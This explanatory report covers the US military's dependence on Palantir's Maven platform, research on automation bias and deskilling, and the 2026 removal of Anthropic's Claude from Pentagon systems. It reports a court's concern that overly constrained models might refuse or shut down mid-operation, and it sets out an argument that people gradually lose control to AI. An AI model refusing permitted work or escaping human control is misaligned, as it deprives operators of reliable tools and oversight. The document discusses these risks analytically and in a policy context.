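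The Pentagon also has faster ways of buying, some of them meant to attract newcomers. Stanley says these have cut the time to choose a vendor from months to days. But Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026) found that Palantir won 40% of the unclassified money spent through one such method in fiscal 2025. The sum was only $27 million, so it is better evidence of who benefits from quick purchases than of where Palantir's revenue comes from. An expert told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) that another fast-track method, the Other Transaction Authority agreement, was also "the perfect way to facilitate sweetheart deals".

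### Security approval and the systems Maven replaced

The security review for a military network ends in a formal approval called an authority to operate. Stanley said that getting from the first public announcement to this approval could take 18 months, and that the office was trying to shorten the process. Maven already runs on unclassified, secret and top-secret networks, so a competitor with an equally good product could start more than a year behind, and a commander in a war is unlikely to wait. The approval is still necessary, because a compromised targeting platform could be disastrous. One former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that the rush to expand Maven had probably left security flaws in it.

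The Pentagon also pays for a system that lets other companies build and run applications on Maven. This makes the Pentagon less dependent on Palantir for any particular tool. But those companies tie their products to Palantir's platform, and a firm that might have offered a rival to Maven may find it easier to sell an add-on.

Stanley said that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analyzing data. This helps users, who no longer have to copy information from one screen to another, but the military can no longer fall back on the systems it retires. The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application, and Stanley wants the platform to cover logistics, force readiness, supply chains and budgets as well. A replacement would then have to do all of these jobs from its first day, or the military would have to divide them among separate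 systems again.

The military can also become locked in to the cloud that a platform runs on. Toh and Mullins link to a September 2025 report in The Register about a custom Navy cloud that the Navy could not move off Microsoft's Azure without rebuilding it. Programmers commonly create this problem when they build on databases, login tools and other services that only one cloud company offers. The owner can copy its data to another cloud, but the software that uses the data must be rewritten. If the same is true of parts of Maven, even full ownership of the data would not make the platform easy to move.

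### Do users like Maven, or is the military stuck with it?

Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco says Maven grows because people like it, and she also thinks it succeeded because it had so little structure. She doubts it would have grown so fast if it had become a program of record earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. She thinks the new status was not strictly necessary, but that it signaled to the services that they should take care of training and maintenance, which they had neglected. She worries that bureaucracy might now stifle the innovation that made Maven popular.

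Feinberg wrote that the new status would bring rigorous testing standards and clear lines of accountability. He has a point, since three Pentagon organizations shared responsibility for Maven for years, and each could blame the others when something went wrong. A single program office is easier to hold responsible. A separate budget line can also help legislators who want to limit the platform, because they can see what it costs and cut its funding.

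The testing is harder to count on. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) found that the Pentagon had sharply cut back its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. It also questions whether the Pentagon can get enough data out of proprietary systems to check how well they perform. A program office needs testers and access to the software to carry out any strict tests it promises.

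Virginia Burger, an analyst at the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, told DefenseScoop that the platform was now "in as permanent a position as a program can get". In the same article, a former senior defense official who supported Feinberg's proposals overall said that Palantir could be locked in "for a decade" if it succeeds in making Maven the one command platform on which all others depend. The Pentagon seems to be moving in that direction. Its budget documents describe a plan to bring command software together on "a single pane of glass", and its spending plans run through 2031. Still, in 2026 Transportation Command described Maven as one of several tools it uses.

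Even a program of record can lose its place, as Palantir's own history shows. The Army once had its own program for analyzing intelligence data, the Distributed Common Ground System, and according to Fortune, the Army kept Palantir from bidding on a new version. Palantir sued in 2016 and won, because the Army had not properly considered commercial products. In 2019 the Army chose Palantir to supply part of the system. The case fits Liebowitz and Margolis's argument, since Palantir expected to profit from correcting a mistake and paid for the lawsuit.

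A large contract does not guarantee that a program will last either. Toh and Ayoub describe a 2018 Army deal with Microsoft, worth up to $22 billion, for augmented-reality headsets. It produced no effective prototype, and the Army reassigned the contract to another company. The military is unlikely to drop Maven for poor performance, because it works well enough that users keep asking for it.

The government also meets resistance when it prefers not to buy a commercial product. In 2026 Palantir filed a protest against the Defense Intelligence Agency, claiming that the agency had unlawfully refused to consider commercial software while modernizing its data analysis. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Palantir also accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money. The preference for commercial products that helped Palantir break into the Army can now make it harder for an agency to build its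 own system.

### Was a better option available, known and affordable?

In 2018 the Pentagon needed a company to replace Google, and Palantir was willing. If choosing Palantir was a mistake, it was due to bad luck. Nothing in the public record shows that a better supplier was available, and few people could have known that software for sorting drone video would lead to a command platform with 100,000 users.

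By May 2024 the Pentagon knew much more. It had been through the Army's fight with Palantir, and Congress had required open interfaces in new major weapons programs since 2019. It may not have had a better platform to choose, but it could have asked for better terms: ownership of the definitions, the right to export them in a form that other software can read, and a promise of help for any successor. Palantir wanted to move from a prototype to five commands, so the Pentagon probably had more bargaining power then than it has had since. If it did not seek those terms, it likely made the kind of avoidable mistake that the test is meant to identify. It may have obtained some of these terms, since the Marine Corps message mentions government-owned interfaces.

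Replacing Maven outright in 2026 would probably have cost too much. The military would have had to get security approval for a new platform, connect it to thousands of data streams and train tens of thousands of people to use it, all during a war.

Keeping a second platform in limited use was a more realistic option. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Under Secretary Emil Michael acknowledged the danger of relying on one supplier, saying the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one AI model. The Pentagon has not adopted the same rule for the platform those models run on. Nobody has published an estimate of what a second platform would cost, but a tenth of the 2027 request for Maven would be about $150 million, more than the Pentagon planned to spend on the entire budget line two years earlier.

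## How does working with AI change a military so that going back costs more?

If the Pentagon owned all of the Maven Smart System's code and could hire any company to run it, the Pentagon would no longer depend on Palantir. But it might still struggle to do without the system, because the armed forces would have arranged their work around it.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that dependence on AI reinforces itself. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. They argue that organizations that let AI guide their decisions outpace those that don't, so the slower ones have to follow. As the pace rises, people need more AI to keep up, at first for emails and paperwork and later for running whole departments. Meanwhile they lose the skills they would need to take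 over again, and switching the AI off becomes harder. A military that removed its AI would be outmatched, so in their view governments have to keep it. People give up control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", without anyone seizing it.

The three support military AI, and the same paper calls its careful use in command and control increasingly essential. Their argument relies on reasoning, without measurements, and is mostly about the economy. Researchers have since measured some of the effects it describes, but seldom in soldiers.

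### Doctrine, training and staff jobs

An army that adopts a major tool also rewrites its doctrine, the official guidance on how its forces fight. According to DefenseScoop, the Pentagon's checklist for such changes covers doctrine, organization, training, materiel, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy. Making Maven a program of record should lead to changes in all eight areas. A later government that wanted to drop Maven would have to rewrite manuals and courses as well as cancel licenses.

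Some units started much earlier. The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, spent years fitting AI into its targeting process. According to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, this cut the time it takes to identify, develop and strike a target from days to minutes. Students at the Army's staff college now practice with AI. An article in the Field Artillery Professional Bulletin (2026) describes a test there that used the commercial version of Claude to examine how AI could change Army processes.

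Army doctrine suggests a limit on AI's role. Commanders frame the problem, choose the approach and accept the risk, while their staff compare options and turn the commander's guidance into orders. An officer whose unit used AI in its command post during a training rotation argued in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that AI should be used only for the staff's work. That would keep the big decisions with people. But many future commanders learn to judge a plan by doing staff work, and they may learn less if software does most of it.

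Staff habits change faster than manuals. One US official told Vincent in September 2026 that staff had to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly so that they would learn the skill. That rule works with any company's model, so it would stay in place if the supplier changed. Another official could use a paid Claude subscription at home to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. People who have worked that way will not want to give it up.

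The best-known evidence on staffing, the comparison of 20 people using Maven with more than 2,000 in 2003, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024). Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise.

The study was meant to explain how the military built the platform, and it doesn't describe how anyone measured the two cells' performance. One cell worked in a war and the other in exercises, and many of the people interviewed had helped to develop Maven. The ratio of 100 to 1 is therefore a rough indication at best. Nor is it evidence that the Army cut 1,980 jobs. But an army can lose its manual capacity without dismissing anyone if it never trains the people the old method would need.

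### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite other evidence that should prompt doubt. It makes a military more dependent on AI because officers who rarely question the software get little practice judging targets themselves.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practiced on five aircraft, then identified ten more, some of them partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

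People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch their answers after its advice. The chance of switching was 20% for participants with the least background in AI, 25% for those with more, and 16% for those with the most. Switching was not always a mistake, since the advice could be right.

Less skilled participants were also more likely to switch after advice from the AI. Those who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time, while those who had got them all wrong switched more than 25% of the time. If trained staff behave the same way, officers whose own skills fade will rely on the software more and then get even less practice. This result is the best experimental hint of the loop that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, although the experiment did not follow anyone over time.

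Soldiers may be better than the public at resisting wrong advice from an AI. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the AI was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the researchers estimated rates of about 8% and 18%.

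Training is a plausible reason for the difference, but the study can't prove it. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the public in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when a machine misses something and gives no alert, as in Kamien's imagined case.

Better software can make the problem worse. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An organization can also build the bias into its procedures. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missile batteries killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faulty automated identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings.

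Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it. A military may be right to rely on software that makes fewer mistakes than tired people, even though the software will be harder to give up later.

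### Do people lose skills when they work with AI?

The clearest causal evidence comes from short experiments on simple tasks. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. The analysis of the second trial included 585 participants. About half solved fraction problems with an AI assistant that already had the answers, and the rest worked alone. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The group that had used AI solved 71% of them, and the other group solved 77%.

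The loss was mostly among people who had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved only 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the people who had worked alone. However, participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short to erode a skill built up over years. The loss probably came from skipping practice and getting used to quick answers.

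*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles while using AI overstated how well they later did on their own. This suggests that a general who watches a staff perform well with Maven learns little about how the staff would do without it.

Research on experienced professionals comes mostly from medicine, where AI helps doctors find growths in the bowel during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of those done in the three months before the centers introduced AI and 22.4% of those done in the three months after.

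This looks like a rapid loss of skill, but the study was not randomized. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several objections to it. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect how many adenomas a doctor finds, and the average number found per procedure did not fall significantly.

A Norwegian trial is more relevant to rollback because it tested doctors after their AI was taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of five millimeters or more.

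| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI in their other procedures, and that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using AI. The trial could have missed a small loss, since three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase.

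These results are weak evidence about soldiers. The doctors still guided the instrument and examined the bowel themselves, while the AI only marked suspicious spots on the screen. A targeting officer leaves much more to Maven, which gathers the data, ranks the aircraft and passes on the order. The doctors had also all learned to work without AI first, whereas a recruit who joins in 2026 may never learn the manual method. Both differences suggest that the military could lose more skill than the doctors did. But armies spend much of their time training and can drill a skill they want to keep. Nobody appears to have published a similar before-and-after measurement of a targeting staff, so it is unknown how much skill such staff lose or how quickly they could recover it.

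### Operational tempo

Operational tempo is the speed at which a force finds targets, makes decisions and acts on them. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before the platform. Army leaders want to go faster, and Probasco describes their goal of making 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, each person in a cell of 20 would have 72 seconds per decision, or less if decisions needed more than one person's attention.

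No staff of that size could keep up by hand. If the military switched Maven off, it would have to find thousands more people or strike far fewer targets. CSIS estimates that the military's old methods would still have allowed roughly 100 strikes a day. Whether that is enough depends on the war's aims, which elected leaders can decide. The military did not keep up its first-day pace, since 13,000 targets in 38 days is about 340 a day.

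An Army staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal (2026) gives some support to the claim that AI creates a need for more AI. Intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, averaged 20 pages with AI. The staff also fed the summaries back into the model, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's objectives five days ahead. A commander who receives several 20-page summaries will be tempted to have AI shorten them, and an error in an early summary could carry over into later ones. But this was one exercise, and a commander can order the staff to keep summaries to three pages.

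The volume of data also makes it harder to go back. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. People could never review them all by hand, so the military has no manual method to go back to. Without AI the military would see less, as it did before Maven, but it could still fight.

The risk grows if the platform takes over more of the decision. A former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that, as a program of record, Maven could in theory be used to do the targeting rather than to suggest targets that people then review. An army that had stopped reviewing targets would have to rebuild that step and work more slowly if it gave up the software.

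### Pressure from rivals

Many armed forces are adopting such tools. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses several systems to combine battlefield data and recommend actions, that Israel has used AI to suggest targets in Gaza, and that the United States, China and Russia are experimenting with AI in their command structures. A government considering giving up its own system has to guess how well its rivals' systems work, because those are secret. It may keep a system it distrusts because it fears a rival's system that doesn't work well.

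Two rivals might both prefer slower and more careful targeting, but neither wants to be the only one to slow down. An agreement could help, but it would be hard to verify because the software a headquarters runs, unlike a missile silo, doesn't show up in satellite photos.

Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right that this pressure is strong, but they go too far when they say it forces governments to rely on automated defense. The Iran war showed that Maven speeds up strikes against a much weaker opponent, but not that an army without such a platform would lose to an equal. The argument also applies only to functions that affect the outcome of a battle. It gives the Pentagon no reason to keep AI in its budgeting, or to reject a rule that a person must check each target.

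Governments have sometimes given up a weapon that a rival kept. President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons program in 1969, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its own. But the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Many officials also doubted that biological weapons were of much military use, whereas commanders do not doubt that Maven is useful.

### Practicing without the technology

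Modern armed forces also depend on satellites and radio networks, and they regularly practice operating without them. The US military jams GPS signals during exercises, and soldiers still learn to navigate with a map and compass. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in celestial navigation, which locates a ship by the sun and stars, but brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. Hendrycks and colleagues warn of "irreversible entanglement", in which people lose the skills they need to take back control. The Navy's example shows that an institution can recover a lost skill if it decides to pay for the training.

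Celestial navigation is unusually easy to recover, because one officer can do it with a sextant, a clock and a printed almanac, and the method has hardly changed in generations. Larger exercises without GPS or radio cost more, because units work more slowly and get less done in each expensive training day. Jamming can also affect civilian aircraft, so the Federal Aviation Administration has to warn pilots in advance.

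For a targeting staff, the cost depends on how much manual capacity the military wants to keep. If a cell of 20 people worked without AI for one day a month, that would take 240 working days a year, or about one full-time job. The cell would keep its own skills, but 20 people working by hand could do only a small fraction of what 2,000 did in 2003. If the Army also kept 200 reservists who could do the work manually and trained them for ten days a year, that would add 2,000 working days, or roughly nine full-time jobs. The wages would be tiny compared with the $1.5 billion the Pentagon requested for Maven in 2027. Equipment would probably cost more than wages, because the reservists would need a working version of the older systems that Maven has replaced.

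No public source seems to describe a regular US exercise in 2026 in which a staff that normally uses Maven has to do its whole job without AI. Existing drills for network loss cover part of the problem, because a unit that loses its network can also lose access to Maven. But those drills prepare units for a temporary interruption, often while a higher headquarters still has its software. After a rollback, every headquarters would lose the software at once, permanently. The closest thing to a test in 2026 was unplanned and only partial, since some staff went back to spreadsheets when Claude was removed but Maven itself kept running.

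## What happened when the Pentagon ordered one company's AI models removed?

The removal of Claude in 2026 is the best test so far of how hard it is to take an AI model out of a working military system. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and it was the first AI model the military approved for its classified networks. Palantir had built it into the Maven Smart System. The Pentagon had to replace Claude while US forces were using it in a war with Iran.

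### The dispute over "any lawful use"

Anthropic had always set limits on what the military could do with Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a person approving each one. These limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the military typed into Claude and had no technical way to enforce them. The limits were in place in July 2025, when the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

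That fall, the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI service for unclassified work, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in all AI service contracts. Anthropic agreed to give up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough because existing surveillance law was not written for what AI can do. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) pointed out that the Pentagon can already collect Americans' social media posts and concealed-carry gun permits. An AI model could combine such records on millions of people, which no team of analysts could do by hand. On weapons, Amodei objected that Claude was not reliable enough for a task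 in which a mistake could kill people. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth held that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations. He told Anthropic's leaders on February 24 that their concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected on more practical grounds. According to Michael, Anthropic had said in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might one day disable its software. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object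 to Claude's use in that operation.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon in court, argued similarly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the military cannot plan with confidence if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael was right that a commander can't wait mid-operation while a company considers a request, but that is a reason to reject exceptions by phone. A contract can ban a use outright and offer no exceptions. Whether a use is lawful is also less clear-cut than it seems, because the Pentagon's own lawyers are usually the first to decide.

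Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply goods for national defense, to obtain Claude without limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused on February 26.

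### Seven months to remove one model

President Trump issued his six-month phase-out order on February 27. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal determination followed on March 3. On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the whole department 180 days, until about September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

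The phase-out period is a sign of how much the military depended on Claude. Hegseth had determined that using Claude was a significant risk to national security, yet his forces kept using it in a war. Agencies that depended on it less needed only days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. Parts of the military also moved quickly. On March 20, a Marine Corps colonel said the Marines would not use Claude in Maven, according to Rozouvan and Barton's *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

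By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, as Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported. On September 10, Michael estimated that 90% of the classified work had moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. On October 5, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, in an article that Prensa Libre ran in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). That was 214 days after the removal order, or about a month late. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) noted that nobody had explained the delay.

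The Pentagon's statement may be incomplete. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, according to news reports that the district court cited. Anthropic offered the model for defensive cybersecurity. It is unclear whether the agency has stopped using it.

### When did Maven stop using Claude?

Michael told reporters in September that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago", according to Vincent. But 吳 (2026), summarizing the BBC's report for a Taiwanese news site in *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具*, wrote that several people told the BBC the military was still using Claude in early October, including for operations against Iran. These sources included former military personnel and contractors, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026).

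Both accounts could be true. The late use may have been part of the 10% of classified work that Michael said had not yet moved, or some Maven users may have kept access to Claude after other models became standard. But if the military was still using Claude in the war in October, that last 10% included some of its most urgent work.

Michael had a reason to call the move smooth, because the Pentagon was defending it in court. The BBC's sources were anonymous, and those who had left the government may not have known which model was running. Records of which model answered each request would settle the question, but the Pentagon does not seem to have released any.

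It is plausible that Maven switched models early, because Palantir runs the platform and could change the model for many users at once. The rest of the work was probably spread over smaller systems that each had to be handled separately. The military's dependence on Palantir may therefore have made it easier to move off Anthropic's models.

### What staff had to rebuild

A platform gives a model its tasks through prompts, which are written instructions. Suppose a prompt tells Claude to list every unit mentioned in an intelligence report and its location, and another program maps the results. A different model might write the locations in a format the map program can't read. Someone would then have to rewrite the prompt and test it on old reports. Every other prompt would need the same check.

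Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters on March 4 that Maven used multiple prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A person familiar with the work expected that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Military developers had also made AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, to sift through large amounts of data, and switching models meant losing them.

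Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, according to a Reuters article in Air Force Times. One official thought the change was wasteful but said people were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". A senior official said developers who missed Claude Code should not have relied on a single tool.

Some staff delayed replacing Claude because they were still using it to create new workflows, which would presumably add to the work of removing it later. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors and officials debated whether to move fully to a rival or keep the option of a quick return to Claude.

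Stalling made some sense for a team that expected a settlement. A team that switched early would have to go through the whole move, then move again if Claude came back. A settlement looked possible at the time. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

The replacements also needed security approval. Kahn, the former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

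### Were the forecasts too pessimistic?

Several people predicted that Claude would be hard to replace. In February, a US official conceded that replacing it quickly would be difficult because rival companies were "just behind" in specialized government uses, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In March, Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

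| Forecast or deadline | What happened |
|---|---|
| February: rivals are too far behind for a quick replacement | Rival models were running on Maven by September |
| March: certification could take 12 to 18 months | The whole removal took about seven months |
| March: all Anthropic products gone within 180 days | It took up to 214 days |
| September 10: the last 10% will move by the end of the month | Reported complete on October 5 |

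Saunders was describing how long certification can take, not predicting when the military would finish. His range fits ordinary practice, since the Pentagon had spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before clearing it for top-secret work. Several things may explain why the replacement went faster. Maven already had its own security approval, and only one of its parts was changing. Some rivals may already have held the clearances they needed. Senior officials wanted the move finished and could put these reviews ahead of others.

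The Pentagon may also have tested the new models less thoroughly than usual, and it does not seem to have published enough about its reviews to rule this out. If the testing was less thorough, a careful replacement would take longer than seven months. There also seems to be no public figure for what the switch cost, so the case is better evidence of how long a replacement takes than of how much it costs.

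### What the courts decided

The Pentagon used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged each use in a separate court. One law, written in 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier when an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the Pentagon had misused that law.

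Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memo by Michael. Its lawyers had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once it is running on a military system, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Lin also ruled that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, but she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier.

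The other law, from 2018, defines the risk more broadly. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 that this law allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product so that it fails, whatever that person's motives.

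Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch". Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), he wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down and cause operations to fail. He also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions on AI safety.

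Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as requiring deception or subversion, because the law lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

Katsas's point about new versions applies to every outside supplier. A military that wants the latest model from OpenAI or Google depends on how that company chooses to train it. An "any lawful use" clause gives the Pentagon the supplier's promise, but no control over training. Excluding Anthropic therefore removed one company's objections but left the Pentagon dependent on how other suppliers train their models.

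The litigation did little to slow the removal. In March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation made under the older law, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief. But in April the D.C. Circuit, citing the active military conflict, declined to suspend the other designation while the case continued. By the time that court ruled in September, most of the work had moved off Anthropic's models.

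Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. A victory could remove Anthropic's label but would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude again. Both lawsuits were about how the government treated a company, and neither asked the judges to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

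### Several models in place of one

Michael did not want to rely on one model again because, he said, the ranking of the best models changes every month and any supplier can fall behind. By September, Maven users had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. According to Michael, they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

In March, a contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both men may have been right when they spoke, because AI models can improve a lot in six months. But Michael was defending his own decision, and neither cited a test.

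Having several models makes the next switch easier only if staff write and test their prompts for more than one. If one team builds all its workflows on ChatGPT and another builds all its workflows on Grok, the Pentagon has two suppliers, but each team is as dependent on a single supplier as before.

Having more suppliers does not necessarily restore limits on use, because Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon that reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called this "safety theater" in a memo to his employees, though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI was taking over Anthropic's business.

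### Would the same order work on Maven?

Claude's removal shows that a military can replace a deeply embedded AI model within months, even during a war. But the Pentagon had advantages it would lack if it tried to remove Maven. Several companies already sold models that could do Claude's job, and Palantir could install them in Maven while it kept running. If the Pentagon had to replace Maven itself, no company would have a running platform in which to install the replacement.

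The Pentagon also kept using AI for the same work, but without Anthropic's two bans. Hegseth accepted months of disruption to gain more freedom in using AI, which is no evidence that he or a successor would accept the same disruption to limit its use.

Some staff stalled and the department missed its deadline, even though the president and the defense secretary backed the order. If Congress or a court ordered the Pentagon to give up a system its leaders wanted to keep, staff who delayed would have less reason to fear for their careers. An agency that expected to win on appeal would also have the same reason to wait as the officials who bet on a settlement with Anthropic.

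## What changes when the supplier is in another country?

The Pentagon and Anthropic fought over Claude under one country's laws and in its courts. A government that buys command or surveillance software abroad can still cancel the contract. But its parliament cannot make a foreign company open its code, change how the software works or keep a service running, and has no say over the supplier's government.

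A foreign supplier's power depends largely on whose computers run the system. Satellite networks and rented clouds run on the supplier's equipment, so the supplier can restrict them at any time. Software on the buyer's own servers can keep running after the two sides cut ties, although the buyer may no longer get updates or repairs.

### Ukraine and the Starshield speed limit

Ukraine's army depends on Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The army uses the ordinary service mostly for communications and a military version, Starshield, for drone strikes and for hunting Russian drones, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026). Starshield is not an AI system, but command software and drones are of little use without a data link.

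Overnight into October 14, 2026, Starshield terminals in Ukraine began dropping out at high speed. Ukraine's armed forces had no warning, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’*. Interceptor drones lost their connection above 161 km/h (100 mph), while the Russian jet-powered drones they chase fly at about 400 km/h. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Starshield worked normally at speed in vehicles Ukraine had sent to other European countries.

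Musk wrote that the US government owns Starshield and that any limits come from the military and ultimately the president. Two US officials and a Western official said the order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). President Trump denied giving the order. He had recently demanded that Ukraine stop striking Russian oil refineries, and Ukrainian and European officials suspected the order was connected to that demand.

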